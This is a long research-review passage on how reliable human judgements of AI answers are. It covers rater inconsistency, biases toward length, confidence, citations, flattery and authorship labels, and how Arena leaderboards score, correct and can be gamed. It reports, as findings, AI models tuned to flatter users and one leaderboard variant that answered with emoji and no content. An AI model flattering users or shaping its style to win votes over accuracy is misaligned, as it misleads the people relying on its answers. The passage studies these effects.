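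These participants were judging which answer they would rather receive, so it's hard to argue that anyone else knew better. Yet they agreed with themselves no more often than strangers usually agree with each other. By the accuracy formula, someone who has a lasting favorite but reports it only 80% of the time will make the same choice on two occasions 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two people with the same tastes and the same unsteadiness would also agree 68% of the time. The comparison is rough, because it ignores ties and the tasks differ, but it suggests that a lot of disagreement could arise without any difference of opinion.

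Some judgements of AI text are steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and later scored some pairs again in reverse order. They repeated the exact score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and were never more than one point off. Repeating an exact score on a five-point scale is harder than choosing the same side twice. The sample is tiny, but people may be more consistent when judging how similar two texts are than when choosing which they prefer.

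Ghafouri and colleagues argue in the conference version of *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels express no preference. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that when researchers repeated political questions months later, many people's answers on several issues were close to random. Converse thought that people without an opinion answer anyway, and later researchers suggested that they do so to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish these "non-attitudes" from preferences that people form on the spot from whatever consideration comes to mind first.

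They looked for both in the PRISM collection, among 44 cases in which a rater had scored an identical exchange twice, with scores at least 15 points apart out of 100. They classified 25 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, including an accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching that one rater scored 89 and then 15. Another 14 (32%) seemed to be preferences constructed on the spot. For example, one rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like inattention or confusion about the task, and only one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

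Those shares describe raters' larger inconsistencies, so they can't show how common inconsistency is. The paper gives two very different figures for that. In the main analysis, a PRISM rater's scores for two near-identical exchanges differed by 15 points or more 20% of the time. In an appendix with a much larger pool of pairs, they differed by that much 55% of the time.

Ghafouri and colleagues take their evidence on wording from the harm ratings in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), for which 100 people each rated 150 requests. They chose three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. In 17% of cases, a rater's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to one request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another. Those two scores are hard to reconcile. However, a single researcher decided which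 requests were equivalent, and smaller differences in scores may reflect real differences in meaning.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that 18.6% of harm verdicts change when the inconsistent raters are removed, but this figure does not match their appendix. For that analysis, they repeatedly drew panels of five raters. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Together these make 28 requests, or 18.7%, so the published figure is probably the sum of the two results. Removing the inconsistent raters would then change about one verdict in nine, instead of nearly one in five. The rate would probably be lower for ordinary requests, because Li, Mire and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline ones.

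The paper's method for identifying inconsistent raters also has a problem. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much a rater's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random selections of that person's scores. By this measure, a careful rater who gives mild privacy requests a 10 and serious ones a 90 could look inconsistent, while someone who gives every privacy request a 70 would look perfectly consistent. The flipped verdicts may therefore come partly from removing people who draw finer distinctions.

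### Should researchers remove disagreement or keep it?

In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) think that developers should preserve legitimate differences between raters as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German) rather than try to remove them, because they reflect the range of values in the population that will use the model. They call these differences "human label variation" and distinguish them from errors such as misclicks and misread instructions, which better training and clearer guidelines can reduce. They want developers to recruit raters as carefully as pollsters recruit respondents, and to publish each rater's labels instead of a single consensus. Where one decision is unavoidable, they suggest following the example of courts, which issue a binding ruling and also record the dissenting opinions.

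PluriHarms gives this view some support. Raters who had experienced more online abuse scored requests as more harmful on average, while more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower scores. Purely random mistakes would not follow such a pattern. But the effects are small. Raters' traits explained about 2% of the variation in scores on their own and 7% in combination with one another, compared with 27% for features of the requests. Li and colleagues say that most of the variation lies between requests, which limits how much any trait could explain.

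Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, take a position between the two. They think the right treatment of disagreement depends on how subjective the task is. If people disagree about how many times a name appears in a document, somebody has miscounted. Some disagreement about whether a remark is sexist will also be carelessness, but the rest comes from people's different experiences and beliefs, and no instructions can settle that without changing the question.

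They also warn against pursuing agreement for its own sake. They retell the story of researchers whose rules for classifying violence on television were so strict that raters agreed very well, but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have accepted.

Preference labels are difficult to place on this scale because one choice can mix several kinds of judgement, and the label records only which answer the rater chose. A rater who compares two answers may be checking whether each has the two paragraphs that the user asked for, whether its facts are right and whether its tone is pleasant. The first check has a definite result, the second usually does, and the third is a matter of taste.

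There is a strong case for keeping a dissenting label if the rater would give it again. If the same person might choose the other answer on another day, the label may not reflect a minority view. To tell these cases apart, researchers need several people to judge each pair and some of those people to judge it twice. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison, which meets neither requirement. PluriHarms has 100 ratings of every request but no repeat ratings by the same person, so it provides good evidence of how much people disagree with each other but can't show whether each person would give the same rating again.

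## Do people who rate AI answers also rely on surface features?

People who rate AI answers do rely on surface features, at least when the quality they are rating is hard to see. They miss more factual errors in confident answers, lawyers often switch their preference to the weaker of two legal documents when it is the longer one, and readers rate a poem lower if they think an AI wrote it. But the effects vary a lot between tasks, and people resist some kinds of padding and flattery. Most features that raise ratings are not the ones that make a witness seem human in a Turing test.

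### From judging identity to judging quality

We can expect people who rate AI answers to rely on surface features for the same reason that judges in a Turing test do. A judge can't see whether a witness is human, so has to infer it from slang, typing errors and other visible signs. Similarly, a rater often can't tell whether an answer is accurate or helpful. Someone comparing two answers about treating a burn, for example, may not know which one a doctor would give. The rater will therefore also go by visible features, such as an answer's length or confident tone, and will sometimes reward them even when the answer is inaccurate or unhelpful.

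Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, describe this process with psychologists' "lens model", in which a person infers a hidden quality from visible cues. If long answers are usually more complete, a rater who favors them will usually be right. Raters make a mistake when they give a cue more weight than it deserves, or keep trusting it in cases where it no longer indicates quality. A correlation between length and votes is therefore weak evidence that raters are making this mistake. Experiments are better evidence if the researchers change a cue and try to hold the quality fixed, or if they know which answer is right.

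### Errors that raters miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether raters can see factual errors. They asked some crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in AI texts, such as news summaries and product descriptions, and others to score the same texts for overall quality. Refusals to answer lowered the quality scores most, and factual errors much less. Agreement between crowdworkers, corrected for chance, was 0.94 for refusals but 0.64 for factual errors, which take more work to check.

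The researchers sometimes slipped in a text that a model had written for a different request. This made the text irrelevant but no less true, and the instructions told workers to judge truth regardless of the request. They still marked factual errors in these texts more often, apparently because once they thought a text was bad, they expected to find other faults in it.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told the models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. They checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error to estimate the true error rates. The crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall and missed more of them in assertive answers. The crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, perhaps partly because good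 answers sound assertive. The missed errors are harder to explain that way, though the researchers admit their own checks weren't strictly unbiased.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, planted the errors. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 versions, some correct and others with wrong facts or bad English, at about 100 or 50 words. American crowdworkers compared the versions, and so did 20 people with master's degrees, whom Wu and Aji call experts. The results are Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which the gap between two scores implies a chance of winning. Converting the gaps gives these chances:

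| Comparison | Crowdworkers prefer the first | Experts prefer the first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words, or correct, 50 words | 67% | 68% |
| Correct or with grammatical mistakes, both 100 words | 61% | 58% |
| Correct or with several major factual errors, both 100 words | 59% | 83% |
| Correct, 50 words, or with several major factual errors, 100 words | 42% | 69% |

The crowdworkers penalised major factual errors about as much as grammatical mistakes, and less than brevity. The experts liked length just as much, but they usually caught the errors. The experts made only 200 comparisons, so their percentages are rough. Some preference for length was legitimate, because level of detail was one of the criteria.

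The major errors were easy for most adults to spot. One answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day against stress, along with "Floga", a combination of yoga and flute playing. So the crowdworkers' problem can't have been only that they had no way of seeing the errors. They seem not to have read closely, even though Wu and Aji made them wait 20 seconds before answering. The argument therefore needs to cover qualities that raters could see with effort as well as those they can't see at all.

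### Length, formatting and citations

Experts may rely on length too. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers compared documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for 30 legal tasks. The researchers varied the model's instructions to produce three levels of quality. Always picking the longer document would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons, whereas the lawyers matched it in 66.9%.

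To separate length from quality, the researchers had the model rewrite the weaker document to roughly reverse the difference in length. If the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the rewrite was meant to have about 1,300. Twelve lawyers then judged 300 of their earlier pairs again. They preferred the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

Yang and colleagues estimate how much of the original preference went with length by assuming that the rewriting reversed the effect of length (L) and left the effect of everything else (Q) unchanged:

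before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q - L = 43.7

Half the difference between the two results gives L = 13.3 percentage points, which leaves Q = 7.0. Length accounts for about two-thirds of the excellent documents' original 20.3-point advantage, although the margin of error puts L anywhere from 5.7 to 20.5 points. If the 43.7% is accurate and reflects an error the lawyers share, asking more lawyers would not restore the intended order.

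But it may not have been an error. The longer rewrites may have contained more useful analysis, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and "excellent" describes only the instructions the model received. The lawyers' original choices are also puzzling, because they favored the better document no more often when it was much longer than when it was slightly longer. They may have noticed which document was longer without caring by how much.

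Effects in everyday votes look smaller. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, a government website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. After accounting for the models' identities and the other features, an increase of one standard deviation, a typical amount, raised an answer's odds of winning by 11.0% for bold text, 8.3% for length and 16.8% for variety of vocabulary. Between two otherwise evenly matched answers, the one with the increase would win about 53%, 52% and 54% of the time, respectively. The answer labelled A won 49.94% of votes, so position made no noticeable difference. Voters can't judge vocabulary at a glance, so at least some of them were probably reading the answers.

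Chen and colleagues found a gap between what people say they value in AI answers and what they rate highly. They used the PRISM collection, in which 1,396 participants first said how much they cared about seven attributes of AI answers. Helpfulness and factuality scored highest, at nearly 90 out of 100 each. But length, formatting and refusal phrases, which the survey had not mentioned, predicted ratings at least as well as text measures the researchers had designed to match the seven attributes. Those measures may have been poor. Participants who cared more about an attribute did favor models that other participants considered strong on it, so they may have known what they wanted but not which features of an answer made them think they were getting it.

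*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people can resist such features. A language model rewrote answers to add padding, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. On average, the added features had a slight negative correlation (-0.12) with the majority's choice. Lists seem to have been an exception. In a sample of ordinary preference data, people also chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had one. Readers can probably tell when extra words add nothing to a short answer about the benefits of exercise, but the lawyers had much longer documents to judge.

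Citations look like evidence of accuracy, but a reader has to open the source to know whether it supports the claim. In *Search Arena* (2025), where people voted on answers from models with web search, irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones (0.29). The crowdworkers in Anthropic's early data similarly liked broken web links. Voters in *SciArena* (2025), which covers questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. Length also mattered less there, with a coefficient of 0.141 compared with 0.33 in Search Arena. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that people marked down answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list, which a reader can check without opening the sources.

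### Agreement and flattery

An answer that agrees with the user can also seem better than it is. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 misconceptions and asked crowdworkers to choose between an answer that explained the mistake and one that convincingly agreed with it. The test was hard because the researchers had used a preference model to pick each agreeable answer from 4,096 attempts. Five people without internet access judged each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. This fits the argument, since a persuasive tone should matter more when the truth is harder to see.

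The crowdworkers were judging a reply to somebody else's mistake, and users who rate replies to their own claims might be more easily swayed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for a general preference for agreement in three datasets of human choices. They used an AI grader to score how much each answer validated the user. When one answer was more validating than the other, people chose it about 59% of the time in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena, but only about 52% in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries.

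Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that users are often right, so much of this agreement is not flattery. Raters' preference for agreement was often strongest when the user's claim was valid. Results were mixed when the user made a mistaken claim about morals or relationships. Answers that validated the claim led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and by 3.4 in Anthropic's data, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters were judging replies to their own messages, which may explain its large gap, though the three datasets differ in many other ways.

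Experiments with live conversations suggest that people mind being contradicted more than they enjoy being flattered. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants rated the answers of a sycophantic AI 9% higher in quality than those of a non-sycophantic one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) also tested an ordinary assistant. They told three versions of GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy first, flatter mildly or flatter strongly, and gave a fourth no special instructions. Then 200 people discussed topics such as the four-day week with one of the versions. (Another 198 used them for feedback on emails.) People rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they rated the flattering versions no higher than the ordinary one.

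In a separate test with factual questions and repeated pushback, the accuracy-first version, which was the least popular, was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the strongly flattering one. Participants could not see this difference because they were discussing opinions and drafts. Strong flattery may even make answers seem worse. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), perceived quality rose as answers went from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell when the validation became excessive.

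### When readers think they know the author

Experiments on authorship connect the two kinds of judgement most directly, because they test how beliefs about who wrote a text affect opinions of its quality. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, used 50 poems by well-known poets, from Chaucer to Sylvia Plath and later, and 50 that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in their styles. In the first experiment, 1,634 people read ten poems each and said whether a person or an AI had written them. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The five poems they least often called human were all by real poets, so they showed the confederate effect by mistaking human writers for machines.

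In the second experiment, 696 people rated ten poems on seven-point scales. The researchers told some of them that a poet had written every poem, told others that an AI had, and told the rest nothing. People who were told the poems were by an AI rated their overall quality 0.8 points lower than people who were told they were by a poet. But the poems an AI had actually written scored about a point higher than the ones humans had written.

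Porter and Machery think readers guessed wrong because they expected to prefer human poems, and so took their enjoyment of a poem as a sign of a human author. They enjoyed the AI poems because these were easier to understand. In the first experiment, readers gave "doesn't make sense" or something similar as a reason 144 times for human poems and 29 times for AI ones. In the second, once the researchers adjusted for readers' opinions of each poem, the AI poems were no longer more likely to seem human. That fits the explanation, but the result is based on only ten poems. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, titled his reply *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). If he is right about the poems, the readers misjudged quality as well as authorship, perhaps because they took ease of reading as a sign of both.

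Other researchers have kept the texts the same and changed only the labels. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a given literary style. One came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 ways, and GPT-4 wrote the other. Without labels, people chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time. With correct labels, they chose it 47.8% of the time, and with the labels swapped, 61.5%. Swapping the labels raised the AI passage's share by about 14 percentage points. Some of this difference may be due to Queneau's fame, because his name was on the human label. The researchers repeated the experiment with neutral labels, but only AI models judged that version.

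The size of the label effect varies widely. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024), raters who couldn't tell human and AI texts apart without labels preferred those labeled "Human Generated" by more than 30%, even when the label was false. In *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (2024), the lead of AI synopses over human ones shrank from 0.257 points to 0.107 when readers knew which were which. Jokes seem to be an exception. In *Perceptions of AI engaging in human expression*, human-written jokes averaged 2.83 for funniness with a human label and 2.77 with an AI label, a difference that could be due to chance. People may not need a clue about a joke's quality to know whether they find it funny.

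These effects probably do little direct damage to preference labels. Raters who compare two AI answers normally know that both come from AI, so this knowledge can't bias them toward either one. It matters more when people compare AI text with human text. Still, the label experiments show that readers' opinions of quality can depend on something that isn't in the text.

### Cues that conflict

The cues that suggest a human author often differ from those that suggest a good answer. Slang and spelling mistakes helped the GPT-4o persona pass as a student in San Diego, but the same kind of mistakes made raters less likely to vote for an answer in Wu and Aji's experiment. People in the Turing Hotel chats typically wrote short messages, while raters of AI answers tend to prefer longer ones.

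In *HumT DumT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) compared how human answers sound with which answers users prefer, using more than 400,000 examples. They measured how human a text sounds by having a small language model estimate how likely it is to follow "he said" or "she said" instead of "it said". Users preferred the less human-sounding answers. Participants in a smaller study found phrases such as "happy to help" wordy and uninformative, and thought it could be misleading for an AI to write "I can imagine that feeling". The measure captures a warm, personal tone, not the ability to pass a Turing test, but the result still gives good reason to doubt that a model with a high win rate in a Turing test would also do well in a preference vote.

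People who rate AI answers may, like judges trying to tell people from machines, judge a hidden property by visible cues. They needn't use the same cues or make errors at the same rate. Judges in one-witness tests took about three in ten people for machines, but that is no reason to think that three in ten preference labels are wrong. Poetry is unusual in that one cue, ease of reading, made the AI poems seem both better and more human.

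### Reasons to doubt the comparison

Surface cues can mislead judges even when nobody is faking them. The poets weren't competing with anyone, and ChatGPT was told only to write a short poem in a given poet's style. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers also trusted assertive answers too much, although the models had no instruction to hide errors. Still, cues ought to be more trustworthy in an ordinary answer about burns than in a Turing test, where the machine is trying to deceive the judge. This difference limits what the most extreme Turing-test results, such as GPT-4.5's 73%, show about ordinary answers, because those results depended on a prompt designed to exploit judges' expectations.

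Raters may also have good reasons to value style. The style of an answer is part of what its reader gets, whereas a witness's spelling in a Turing test matters only as evidence of whether the witness is human. Headings help someone who is looking for one step in a long set of instructions, and a poem is hardly separable from its style. Some cues also track accuracy. Hosking and colleagues found fewer factual errors in answers with more complex language. Chen and colleagues found that PRISM participants who asked for shorter answers gave less weight to length in their ratings, as one would expect if the ratings partly reflected real tastes. It is therefore hard to treat every effect of style as a bias. But these reasons do much less to justify relying on style when raters are supposed to be judging facts, as when they missed errors because an answer was worded confidently.

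Many rating tasks include content that people can check, whereas a judge in a Turing test can't check the identity of a hidden witness. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed almost perfectly on whether a model had refused a request, and Sharma and colleagues' raters did better on misconceptions that were easier to recognise. But raters don't always check what they could, as with the ten cups of coffee in Wu and Aji's study. The comparison with Turing tests therefore fits best where checking an answer would take knowledge or time that the rater doesn't have.

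## What does unreliable judgement do to human-preference leaderboards?

Random mistakes by voters shrink the gaps between models on a leaderboard but, given enough votes, don't change their order. Mistakes that many voters share can put the wrong model on top. The operators of the largest leaderboard have corrected for some shared biases, such as favoring long answers, but its top models now score so close together that even a small uncorrected bias could change their order.

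### How votes become scores

That leaderboard opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count only if the models were still anonymous, so a visitor can't simply vote for a favorite company. Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

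Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, then stretches the scores to resemble the Elo ratings of chess players. If voters prefer one model to another with probability p, the gap between their scores is:

gap = 400 × log10(p/(1 - p))

The formula allows only wins and losses, so Arena counts each tie as one win and one loss, and each decisive vote as two wins or two losses, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025). A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear in the ranking, under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

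### What pooling removes and what it leaves

Suppose that people who compare answers carefully prefer model A to model B 60% of the time. That gives A a lead of 70 points. Now suppose that 30% of votes are random, because some visitors click anything to see the names. The careful 70% still favor A 60% of the time, and the random votes split evenly:

0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.57

A's lead shrinks to 49 points, but A stays ahead. No amount of random voting can reverse the order on average, as long as some people vote carefully. However, A's share of the votes is now seven percentage points above half instead of ten, so Arena needs about twice as many votes to be equally sure that A is better.

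A shared preference can instead reverse the ranking. If 25% of voters always choose B because they like its style, and the rest vote as before, A wins 0.75 × 0.60 = 45% of votes. B then leads by 35 rating points, although the other 75% of voters still favor A 60 to 40. If one voter in six always chose B, the two would tie.

The Turing test shows the same thing with a known right answer. Judges picked the real person over GPT-4.5 with its persona in only 27% of games. If three judges each had a 27% chance of being right, independently of one another, a majority of them would be right when all three were, or when exactly two were:

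0.27³ + 3 × 0.27² × 0.73 = 0.18

If each judge is right 27% of the time and every game is equally hard, a majority of three judges would be right less often than a single judge, and a majority of 101 would be right less than once in a million games. If instead some people convinced every judge that they were human and others convinced none, a majority would be right 27% of the time, the same as a single judge. On Arena's scale, a ranking based on which player judges took for human would put GPT-4.5, with its 73% win rate, 173 points ahead of the people it played against.

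B's lead in Arena's ranking is correct as a measure of what visitors prefer, but it misleads people who take it to show which model is more accurate or capable. Arena's operators have tried to separate style from substance.

### Taking style out of the scores

In August 2024, the operators asked why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked so low. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, answered by adding style to the Bradley-Terry formula, almost as if it were another competitor. For length, the chance that A beats B becomes:

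P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(sA - sB + g × d)))

Here d is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by the sum of their lengths. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) give a d of 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 give 0.33, because the same 20 tokens matter more in short answers. g measures how much voters reward length. The operators estimate it from all the votes, together with the models' scores. If longer answers win more often than the models' strengths would predict, g is positive, and a model that wins often because of length gets a lower score. The operators added similar terms for headings, bold text and lists.

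The ranking changed noticeably. GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose. On a subset of difficult requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved up to tie for first and Llama-3.1-405B climbed to third. Length had by far the largest effect, which fits the finding that lawyers often switched to the weaker of two documents when it was longer.

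But style control can also remove too much. Li and colleagues point out that a model that works through a problem step by step may both write more and be right more often. The formula would then attribute to length some wins that the model earned by reasoning well. They call their analysis observational and want to run randomised trials, which would show the effect of length on its own.

It can also remove too little, because it covers only the features somebody thought to measure. The operators later developed a sentiment control for emoji and positive tone. In August 2025, they went back to the ordinary formula for their search leaderboard because style had different effects there, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

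New biases can also appear when the voting procedure changes. Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its one-model chats into comparisons partway through. The operators found that voters in these comparisons favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. The operators added a term to the formula for each bias, which they could do because they know each answer's position and company. They can't correct for mistakes that voters miss in the same way, because nobody has a comparable record of which answers contained them.

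### Models built to win votes

Companies can also design a model to appeal to voters. In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on the leaderboard, which puzzled users who found it worse than models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* describes the leaderboard version, which differed from the one Meta had released, as "optimized for conversationality". In an example from Surge AI, a company that sells human-rated data, the model was asked what time it was and responded with bullet points, bold text and emoji without answering the question.

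LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons and said it would add the public version to the ranking. It said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and promised to change its own rules.

Someone had adjusted the model's manner to suit the people judging it, as with GPT-4.5's persona. Judges who picked GPT-4.5 as the human were wrong, but some Arena voters may have wanted a chattier assistant, in which case their votes were not mistakes.

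Meta had also tested many versions before the release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on two million comparisons and found 27 private Meta models on Chatbot Arena in a single month, plus another 16 on its leaderboard for image understanding. A company could test several versions under code names and publish only the score of the one it released. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say they became interested when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few comparisons.

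Testing many versions helps a company partly through luck. Every score contains some random error, so the best of several scores is probably too high. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting the same small Cohere model twice without telling the operators. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. When they submitted two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

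LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the two identical copies had overlapping error bars, so the difference between their scores was statistical noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can choose the higher of two scores benefits from the noise.

The size of the benefit is more open to dispute. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but elsewhere it reports about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena says these numbers depend on how much the simulated versions were assumed to differ, and puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

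A rough calculation supports the lower figure if luck is the only advantage. In November 2026, a model with about 4,300 votes had a margin of error of 10 points either way. If this is the usual 95% interval, the typical error is about 5 points. The highest of 50 such scores will be too high by about 2.25 times the typical error on average, or about 11 points. Even an 11-point gain would have lifted the tenth-placed model to fourth at the time.

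LMArena adds, correctly, that the gain from luck disappears as new votes come in after the release. It also says that helping companies find their best model is good, which is true only if "best" means most popular with the voters. A company that tests 27 versions will tend to choose the one whose style voters like most, and new votes won't remove that advantage, because the new voters probably have the same tastes.

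Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed by LMArena's first public reply because he thought it ignored the incentive for companies to submit dozens of models and quietly discard the low scores.

There is also some evidence that training on Arena's data teaches a model to do well on Arena in particular. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data used to train their models from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the models improved little on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 requests and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show how human voters would respond. That is a fair reason to doubt the size of the effect, but it doesn't explain why the gains didn't carry over to other tasks.

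The two sides also disagreed about who gets this data. The paper estimates that Google's and OpenAI's models together received about 40% of it, while fully open-source models received 8.9%. LMArena put the share of open models at 40.9%. Most of the gap between the two figures for open models comes from definitions. The paper counts models with downloadable weights separately, at 29.7%, and adding them to the fully open-source models gives 38.6%.

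The researchers wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of discarded versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once. Arena's rules of April 2026 require neither. Companies may still test several unreleased versions, receive the scores privately and withdraw models. Arena does mark a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This corrects for luck, but not for tuning models to voters' tastes. Arena also sells evaluations to the companies it ranks, so it has a reason to keep private testing attractive to them.

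### When two votes decide first place

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes they would have to delete to change the top-ranked model. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and recalculated the scores. In a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, deleting two changed which model ranked first.

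| Ranking | Votes or games | Deletions that change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human raters | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

The top two models on Chatbot Arena were both versions of GPT-4. The two deleted votes were losses by the second-placed version to Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets count heavily in the Bradley-Terry model, where the downward pull on a model's score is about 0.5 for a loss to an equal opponent and 0.9 for a loss to an opponent it should beat 90% of the time. The researchers showed the two votes to GPT-5.1, which rated both as untypical of what users would prefer.

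The test mainly shows that the two GPT-4 versions were too close to separate. It doesn't show that two careless people decided the ranking, because deleting 17 of almost 110,000 basketball games also changes the top team, and nobody disputes who won a basketball game. Any ranking is this fragile when the leaders are nearly equal and someone can choose which results to delete.

MT-bench, in which experts rated answers to 80 carefully designed questions, was much more stable. Huang and colleagues think this is likely due to the experts and the questions. Another possible reason is that MT-bench compared only six models, so the gaps between them could be larger. Expert raters can't be the whole explanation, because a version with a language model as the judge was also fairly stable. Changing its leader required deleting 40 of 2,400 judgements, or 1.7%.

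### Careless and dishonest votes

Arena's visitors are volunteers who come to use the models and aren't paid to vote carefully. To test the effect of random voting, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, replaced a tenth of about 55,000 real votes with random ones. Of the three models they followed, one stayed in 21st place, one rose from 39th to 34th and one fell from 36th to 41st.

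This is consistent with the calculation in which random votes left the order unchanged, because that calculation describes the average over very many votes. These three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the comparisons. With so few votes on each model and so many models close together in the middle of the table, chance alone can move a model several places. The two models also moved in opposite directions, which fits chance better than bias.

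Dishonest votes do more damage because they all favor the same model, like the votes from people who always chose B for its style. When Zhao and colleagues gave a tenth of the votes to someone promoting one model, each of the three models rose at least four places when it was the one promoted. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reports larger simulations in which a few hundred dishonest votes among 1.7 million could noticeably change the top of the ranking. These simulations don't show that anyone has rigged the real leaderboard.

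Careless votes are hard to filter out one at a time. Zhao and colleagues had four motivated students, with no time limit, rate answers to open-ended questions such as how to improve the education system. The students' chance-corrected agreement was at most 0.27 on any aspect of the answers, and sometimes below zero. So an unusual vote may come from someone who clicked at random or who thought hard and disagreed. A person's whole voting record is more informative, because even people who disagree about single answers tend to rank the models similarly overall.

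Arena's operators now use such records. Since September 2025, they have removed votes from people whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal. According to the changelog, these votes are arbitrary and not based on answer quality. The operators also limit repeated requests, which removes about 10% of votes, and discard conversations in which the visitor tries to find out a model's name, which removes less than 4%. These filters should reduce random and dishonest voting. They can't do much about a preference most honest voters share, because those voters' patterns look normal.

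### The ranking in late 2026

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly report on Arena, gives these scores for text in the week of 16 to 22 November.

| Rank | Model | Score | Error bar | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 | ±10 | 4,262 |
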